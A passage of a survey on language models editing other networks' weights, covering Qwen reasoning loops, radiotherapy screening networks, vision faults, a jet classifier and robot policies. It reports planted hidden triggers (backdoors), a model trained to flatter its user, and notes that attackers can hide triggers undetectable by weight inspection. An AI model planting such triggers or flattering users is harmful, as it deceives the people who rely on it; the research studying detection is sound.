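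*WARP* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extended guaranteed repair to the second-to-last layer of BERT, a language network with about 110 million weights. BERT is still more than 50 times smaller than GPT-J, which MEMIT can edit. WARP changes one matrix with an update similar in form to ROME's rank-one edit. It estimates the effect of each change from gradients, solves for the best update and repeats until the real network classifies every listed case correctly. The guarantee therefore holds only if the procedure reaches that point, which it did in all four tests.

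In one test, Hsu and colleagues corrected BERT on 105 sentences designed or altered to make networks misjudge whether a review was positive, while requiring it to keep its answers on 800 ordinary reviews. The repaired network met all these requirements, and its accuracy on new attacks rose from 23.2% to 64.7%, compared with 56.7% after fine-tuning all its layers. But it misclassified about 146 of 2,000 other ordinary reviews that it had classified correctly just before the repair. Fine-tuning caused about 124 errors on those reviews.

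## Language models that edit the weights of other networks

Provable repair starts from a requirement written as a formula. A language model could instead start from a description in ordinary words, examine another network's weights and rewrite the ones that cause the problem. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) reported on 2 November, in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had done this without gradient training. They call the practice weight-space programming. Other groups tested the idea within weeks, and some compared it with retraining, which was missing from the first post.

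### Reasoning loops in a small Qwen model

The best-known experiment concerns Qwen3.5-0.8B, an Alibaba model with 0.8 billion weights. As its developers warn, when it reasons at length before answering, it often repeats the same few lines until it reaches its output limit. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, 93% of its answers reached the limit of 32,768 tokens, and it scored 7.9%.

Takehi and colleagues asked Astra to make the model better at mathematics. Astra could use Python to inspect and change the weights, and could run the model on batches of text up to 50 times, but it could not use gradients. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, reconstructs what it did from the released logs:

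1. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts. Each pair contained a productive piece of reasoning and a version of it that went round in circles.
2. It ran all eight texts through the model and averaged the hidden states at one layer, separately for the looping and the productive texts. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, is the loop direction, u.
3. It turned to the second feed-forward matrix, the kind that ROME edits, in layers 15 and 19. This matrix's output is a weighted sum of its columns. The dot product u · w shows how far a column w pushes the hidden state towards looping.
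4. It changed selected columns by the rule: new w = w − α × (u · w) × u.

Suppose u = (1, 0) and a column is w = (0.5, 2), so u · w = 0.5. With α = 1, the column becomes (0, 2) and no longer pushes towards looping. With α = 6, it becomes (−2.5, 2) and pushes away from looping. The second number stays the same because it is unrelated to looping.

Astra chose the columns and α by trial and error on practice problems.

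| Edit to layers 15 and 19 | Accuracy on practice problems |
|---|---|
| None | about 9% |
| Every column, α = 1 | 33% |
| Every column, α = 3 | 48% |
| Random direction | 12.5% |
| 64 columns per layer, α = 6 | 55% |

Each column has 1,024 entries, so the final edit covered 2 × 64 × 1,024 = 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the model. The MATH-500 score rose to 48.1%, and the share of answers that hit the token limit fell to 33.1%. The score on IFEval, which tests instruction following, rose from 21.0% to 62.3%, although Astra had practised only on mathematics.

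The same approach barely helped Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that rarely loops. Its mathematics score rose from 6.8% to at most 7.7%. Takehi and colleagues concluded that an edit can remove an obstacle that hides an existing ability but can't add a new ability.

### Cheaper ways to stop the loops

A user can avoid most of the loops by leaving Qwen's extended reasoning off, which is the default. Radar Digital's *GPT-6 Astra fixes Qwen flaw without retraining at MIT* (2026) reports that Carlos Toledo, an independent researcher, got 44% on MATH-500 this way with the original weights. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) gives a range of 44% to 52%. Other settings differed too, so these scores aren't directly comparable with Astra's 48.1%, but they make the sixfold gain look much less impressive.

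Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, praises the release of complete logs but objects that Astra made only one attempt at each budget. The MATH-500 score reached only 14.1% with 25 runs of the model instead of 50, and the IFEval score was lower with 25 runs than with 10. Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*, had Astra search three times for an edit to the same Qwen model, and its MATH-500 score rose by 29.45, 5.00 and 27.30 points. The best edit changed 1,023 weights and the worst about a million. Astra kept the original weights in the end in 6 of their 16 searches, which covered seven tests and two sizes of Qwen.

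Critics also doubt that the Qwen edit shows a new kind of skill. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, describes it as a known method for steering a model that a competent researcher would also have tried. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, points out that Astra named the game a small network played just by looking at the network's weights, but did not fix Qwen that way.

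Barry showed that ordinary software could do most of Astra's search. The edit adds a multiple of u to each column, so the only unknowns are those multiples, v. If h is the list of activations that multiply the columns at one token, the edit adds (v · h) × u to the hidden state. Barry therefore solved a linear program:

minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + …, subject to

- v · h ≤ −δ for every looping token
- −ε ≤ v · h ≤ ε for every productive token

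The first condition requires a push of at least δ away from looping, and the second allows almost no change elsewhere. This approach resembles Sotoudeh and Thakur's provable repair. However, no v met every condition, so Barry penalised violations instead of forbidding them, which means the result has no guarantee.

| Edit | Weights changed | MATH-500 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 7.0% | 22.9% |
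| Astra's | 130,188 | 50.9% | 61.9% |
| Linear program, Astra's direction | 16,291 | 51.7% | 59.7% |
| Linear program, direction from a repetition detector | 16,271 | 47.8% | 60.4% |

The program took a couple of minutes, compared with about eight hours for that part of Astra's search, and changed an eighth as many weights. But Barry reused Astra's choice of layers and designed the program after seeing that this kind of edit worked.

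Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, added the missing comparison with retraining. Syed fine-tuned at most 139,750 of Qwen's weights on the model's own correct answers, which took two to nine minutes on one chip. With a limit of about 4,000 tokens, the fine-tuned model scored 39.5% and Astra's version 6.7%. At the full limit, Astra's version scored 52.1% and the fine-tuned model about 45.6%. Astra's edit combined with the fine-tuning at half strength scored 62.2%, so the two methods seem to fix partly different things.

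### A radiotherapy test against fine-tuning

The closest comparison between this kind of editing and retraining is in Nusrat and Nusrat's *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (2026). They trained small networks to screen requests for head-and-neck radiotherapy plans. Each network takes eight numbers as input, such as the dose wanted in the tumour and the limit for the spinal cord, and either sends the request to automated planning or escalates it to a physicist and a physician. Four written rules determine which requests need escalation.

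The researchers planted flaws in 18 networks through the training data:

- In 12 networks, one rule applied during training only when a second rule applied too. The network could ignore the first rule and still pass every test drawn from the same data.
- In three, the training labels followed an outdated rule that allowed the spinal-cord limit to be up to 3 gray (a unit of radiation dose) too low.
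- In three, a hidden trigger sent certain requests to automated planning if the tumour volume fell within a narrow range.

The first kind is a shortcut, like relying on chest drains to identify pneumothorax in X-rays, but here the researchers knew exactly what the network had failed to learn.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 received the rules and each network's 433 weights and biases. It had no example requests and could not run code. It identified the flaw in 16 of the 18 networks, missing two of the three triggers, and its edits removed all 16 flaws. Without the weights, it guessed the wrong kind of failure, so the diagnoses did not come from the rules alone.

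The spinal-cord repairs show how small an edit can be. Suppose a unit calculates

max(0, 2 × (lowest achievable dose − limit) / 10 − 0.6)

It switches on only when the lowest achievable dose exceeds the limit by more than 3 gray. Changing the constant −0.6 to 0 makes it switch on as soon as the lowest achievable dose exceeds the limit. The actual repairs changed one to three such constants. Restoring an ignored rule about the jaw required changing between 21 and 53 weights, because Opus had to build a new detector out of units that the network hardly used.

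Nusrat and Nusrat then fine-tuned the same flawed networks on 200,000 correctly labelled requests, using two settings. They tested every resulting network on 416,809 requests.

| Method | Networks repaired | Weights changed, of 433 | Correct decisions broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5's edits | 16 of 18 | 1 to 53, median 3 | None in 14 repairs, 2 and 18 in the other two |
| Fine-tuning, constant step size | 18 of 18 | 378 to 431 | 0 to 2,538, median 32 |
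| Fine-tuning, original training schedule | 18 of 18 | 432 or 433 | 0 to 114, median 3 |

Retraining with the better setting took about three seconds, repaired the two networks that Opus could not, and typically introduced only three errors in more than 400,000 decisions. The first row also leaves out a failed edit to one of the trigger networks, in which Opus reported a flaw that didn't exist and broke 1,181 correct decisions.

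Fine-tuning had an advantage, though, because its labelled requests included the kind that each network got wrong. Those examples in effect showed where the flaw was, whereas Opus was given no requests. The written rules could label any number of requests at no cost, but for X-rays, a hospital would have to find the rare cases and pay experts to label them.

Opus's edits are also much easier to check. A physicist can read three changed weights and know that the rest of the network hasn't changed since the hospital approved it. But an edit that changes only a few weights can still fail badly. Some of Opus's repairs set weights as large as 20 million, and a common 16-bit number format can't hold values above about 65,500. Every edit with a weight of 100,000 or more failed in that format. In all but one of those cases, the network then sent every request to automated planning, including those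 that needed a person.

These flaws can be found without a language model. An ignored rule leaves weak weights on its inputs, and a simple statistic identified the ignored rule in all 12 networks. A second statistic found the three shifted limits. The researchers chose both statistics knowing what kinds of flaw to look for, whereas Opus found the flaws without being told the kind and also wrote the repairs. Running all 21 networks on test requests and comparing their decisions with the written rules took 0.4 seconds and separated every flawed network from the three healthy ones.

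### Vision models that break when they move

Networks that process images can also fail because of errors introduced when engineers move them to a new system. The new system may swap the red and blue channels or store some weights in the wrong order. The model still runs but gives worse answers. Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?*, planted such faults in four standard networks that classify images, outline objects or detect them. An agent running on Opus 5.5 could read the weights and run the model up to 50 times on a few hundred images. In most rounds, the researchers did not tell it whether anything was wrong.

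Li and colleagues counted a repair as successful if it restored at least 80% of the lost score. The agent repaired 123 of 162 faulty models and edited none of the 21 healthy ones. The repair worked in 115 of the 124 runs where the agent correctly named the fault and its location, and in none of the runs where its diagnosis was wrong.

The researchers made an object detector miss objects by adding 6 to its score for "background". Two agents found the change by adding up the detector's biases, the constants included in each category's score. In a classifier of this type, the gradient for each bias is the predicted probability of that category, minus 1 if the category is correct. The probabilities add up to 1, so the gradients add up to zero, and plain gradient steps leave the sum of the biases unchanged. Since the biases start near zero, their sum should still be about zero after training.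 The agents found a sum of 6.03, all of it in the background bias, and subtracted it.

To test whether a script could do the same job, Li and colleagues wrote one that checked for a list of known faults, which they compiled after seeing the agent's solutions. The script repaired 30 of 48 faulty models, and the agent repaired 33. The researchers then invented five kinds of fault that were new to both. The agent repaired all 15 models with these faults, and the unchanged script repaired 4. The researchers had picked faults that the script did not cover and could have added five more checks to it, but the agent doesn't need anyone to think of the fault beforehand.

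Fine-tuning usually did worse than the agent, and it lowered the accuracy of healthy image classifiers by 1.9 to 13 points. But it used only 200 to 500 labelled images, so this is weak evidence against retraining with plenty of data. If the original copy of the model is available, Li and colleagues recommend the simpler remedy of comparing the broken model with it.

Bolla, Upadhayula and colleagues (2026), in *Can an LLM Repair a Language Model in Weight Space*, reached a similar result with faults planted in five small language models. The editing model chose among ready-made numerical repairs. On SmolLM2, it scored 74.5% on a word-completion test, the same as a fixed repair that involved no choice, while fine-tuning a small added set of weights scored 87.0%. On Pythia, the editing model scored 65.6%, the fixed repair 66.1%, and fine-tuning alone zero. Editing Pythia first and then fine-tuning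 it reached 71.4%, so a repair can sometimes give retraining a better starting point.

### Flaws that nobody planted

Planted faults have a known inverse, such as swapping two channels back, but a shortcut that a network learned by itself may not have one. *Weight-space programming and mechanistic interpretability for model editing in particle physics* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and Petersen, 2026) reports such a shortcut in OmniLearned, a network that classifies jets, the sprays of particles that come out of high-energy collisions. Adding a single photon with 0.1% of a jet's momentum cut the share of jets of one type that the network recognised from 80% to 54%, though it should have made almost no difference.

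The researchers traced this to the training data. One collection of jets left out the faintest neutral particles and another included more of them, so the network could tell from a faint particle which collection a jet came from. They tried to repair the weights by fine-tuning, by having Opus 5.5 agents edit them, and by removing three directions found with sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break hidden states into simpler features. They also tried deleting the faint particles before the jet reached the network.

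| Method | Jets recognised despite the extra photon | Response to real changes in a jet (original = 1) | Weights changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 54% | 1 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning | 79% | 0.90 | 63,240 |
| Removing three directions | 78% | 0.78 | 1,533 |
| Agents' edit | 79% | 1.01 | 10,122 |
| Deleting faint particles from the input | 79% | 1 | 0 |

The agents' edit disturbed the network's other behaviour less than fine-tuning did, and it generalised better. When the researchers trained a new output to estimate a jet's mass, the extra photon changed the estimate by 10.6 units in the original network, 5.0 after fine-tuning and 1.1 after the agents' edit. This is fairly good evidence that editing can work on a natural flaw, but the agents could look up what the network should have answered for any jet. Agents that had only a description of the flaw left almost three times as much of it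 in place. The remaining error also differed by up to a factor of three between runs with identical instructions.

The simplest remedy, a filter on the input, did as well as any other. It removed about 99% of the problem without changing any weights, but it works only because physicists could state exactly which particles to delete.

*Weight-Space Programming for Targeted Repair of Robot Foundation Models* (Coelho and Solowjow, 2026) addresses natural failures in π0.5, a network with 3.35 billion weights that controls robot arms from camera images. In simulation, the robot kept getting stuck in the same ways, for example by hovering above a bell without pressing it. An Opus 5.5 agent looked for a pattern of activity that marked the stuck state. It then rewired two units the network hardly used so that they added a corrective movement in that state. Each edit changed about 6,000 weights.

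| Task | Success before | Success after | Scenes fixed | Scenes broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit a block with a hammer | 56.5% | 70.5% | 41 | 13 |
| Press a bell | 87.3% | 96.7% | 29 | 1 |
| Put objects in a basket | 67.7% | 84.4% | 121 | 37 |

Two other edits, for putting a can in a pot and turning a switch, brought no significant improvement. Reversing the bell edit made the robot hover more often, so the edit worked as intended. But after the hammer edit, the robot failed in 13 of the 113 scenes (12%) that it had handled before, and after the basket edit it failed in 11%. Editing only 0.0002% of the weights did not prevent these negative flips. Coelho and Solowjow don't report how many scenes would change outcome if the same policy ran twice, so some of the flips may be due to chance.

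The edit to the basket policy also improved on retraining. The policy's developers had already fine-tuned it for that one task, but it still closed the gripper beside the object in 84 of 505 scenes. The edit reduced those failures to 12.

### From frequent failures to rare ones

All these failures were easy to reproduce. Qwen looped on 93% of the test problems, the robot missed the block in 43% of its runs, and adding a faint photon disturbed the jet classifier every time. An editor can therefore compare many failures with many successes and look for what differs inside the network. The hip-fracture detector, by contrast, missed only one badly displaced fracture among 74. An editor can't average over a single X-ray, and an edit that fixed that miss might do nothing for the next one.

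An editor would have plenty of examples of the cyclic blunder in Go, because an adversary can produce as many losing positions as needed. But the blunder would be hard to fix because KataGo's network seems not to recognise rings properly. The editor would have to add an ability, which Astra failed to do with Gemma, rather than remove an obstacle.

Language models can add a missing ability to a network when they can write that ability as a program. Opus did this with the jaw rule, and Astra wrote small networks that play simple video games. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) describes such networks as "programs in disguise". In the same study, Astra wrote a network to read handwritten digits, but it had no program to translate for this task. The network did worse than a simple classifier that compares each image with a template. Reading X-rays is much more like reading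 digits than like applying the jaw rule.

Generality is also a problem. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Skianis and Likas, 2026), several editing models wrote new tasks into smaller language models from a few examples. The edited models were about as accurate as models fine-tuned on the same examples, but less accurate when the wording changed. *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming* (2026) tests requests closer to an ordinary correction, such as stopping an image classifier from confusing two categories. Li and colleagues report that accuracy after those edits stayed three to four points below the unedited network's, a larger loss than in many of the fine-tuning runs in the radiotherapy study.

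### Certifying that nothing else is wrong

A hospital that repairs one flaw also wants to know whether others remain. Nusrat and Nusrat gave Opus five healthy networks to audit. It found no flaw in two of them, and said the same of a third only after they demanded an answer. It never reached a conclusion about the fourth. In the fifth, it reported a flaw that wasn't there and proposed an edit that would have made 2,018 correct decisions wrong. A safety filter interrupted most of these audits, which may have made the results worse.

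The early networks in that study had a second flaw that nobody had planted. When a request's only problem was a missing structure, they sent it to automated planning about a quarter of the time. Opus found and repaired the planted flaw in all four networks but did not report the other one. Li and colleagues saw the same thing in their vision models, where the agent often stopped after repairing a larger fault that masked another. None of 12 runs found the one flipped filter masked by a set of scrambled channels.

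The vision agent raised no false alarms on 21 healthy models, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. By the calculation used for Waymo's school-bus record, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 13%. The agent also declared 12 faulty models healthy, all of them networks without a usable record of what their internal signals should look like. When Li and colleagues supplied such a record for one of these networks, the agent missed none of its faults.

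Reading weights becomes much harder in larger networks. Takehi and colleagues gave Astra two copies of a language model with 270 million weights, one of which they had trained to agree with its user. Astra failed in all four attempts to identify the trained copy from the weights alone. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, warns that an editor may find a successful edit through search rather than understanding, and would then have no special knowledge of what else the edit changed. Deliberate sabotage is even harder to detect, because an attacker can build a hidden trigger that no efficient inspection of the weights would reveal.

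Nusrat and Nusrat expect a formal verifier to do better than a language model on a network of 433 weights with four written rules. Without such rules, a hospital has to test an edited network on cases with known answers, as it would a retrained one. Nusrat and Nusrat advise repeating the full approval process after any edit and running the tests in the number format the clinic will use.
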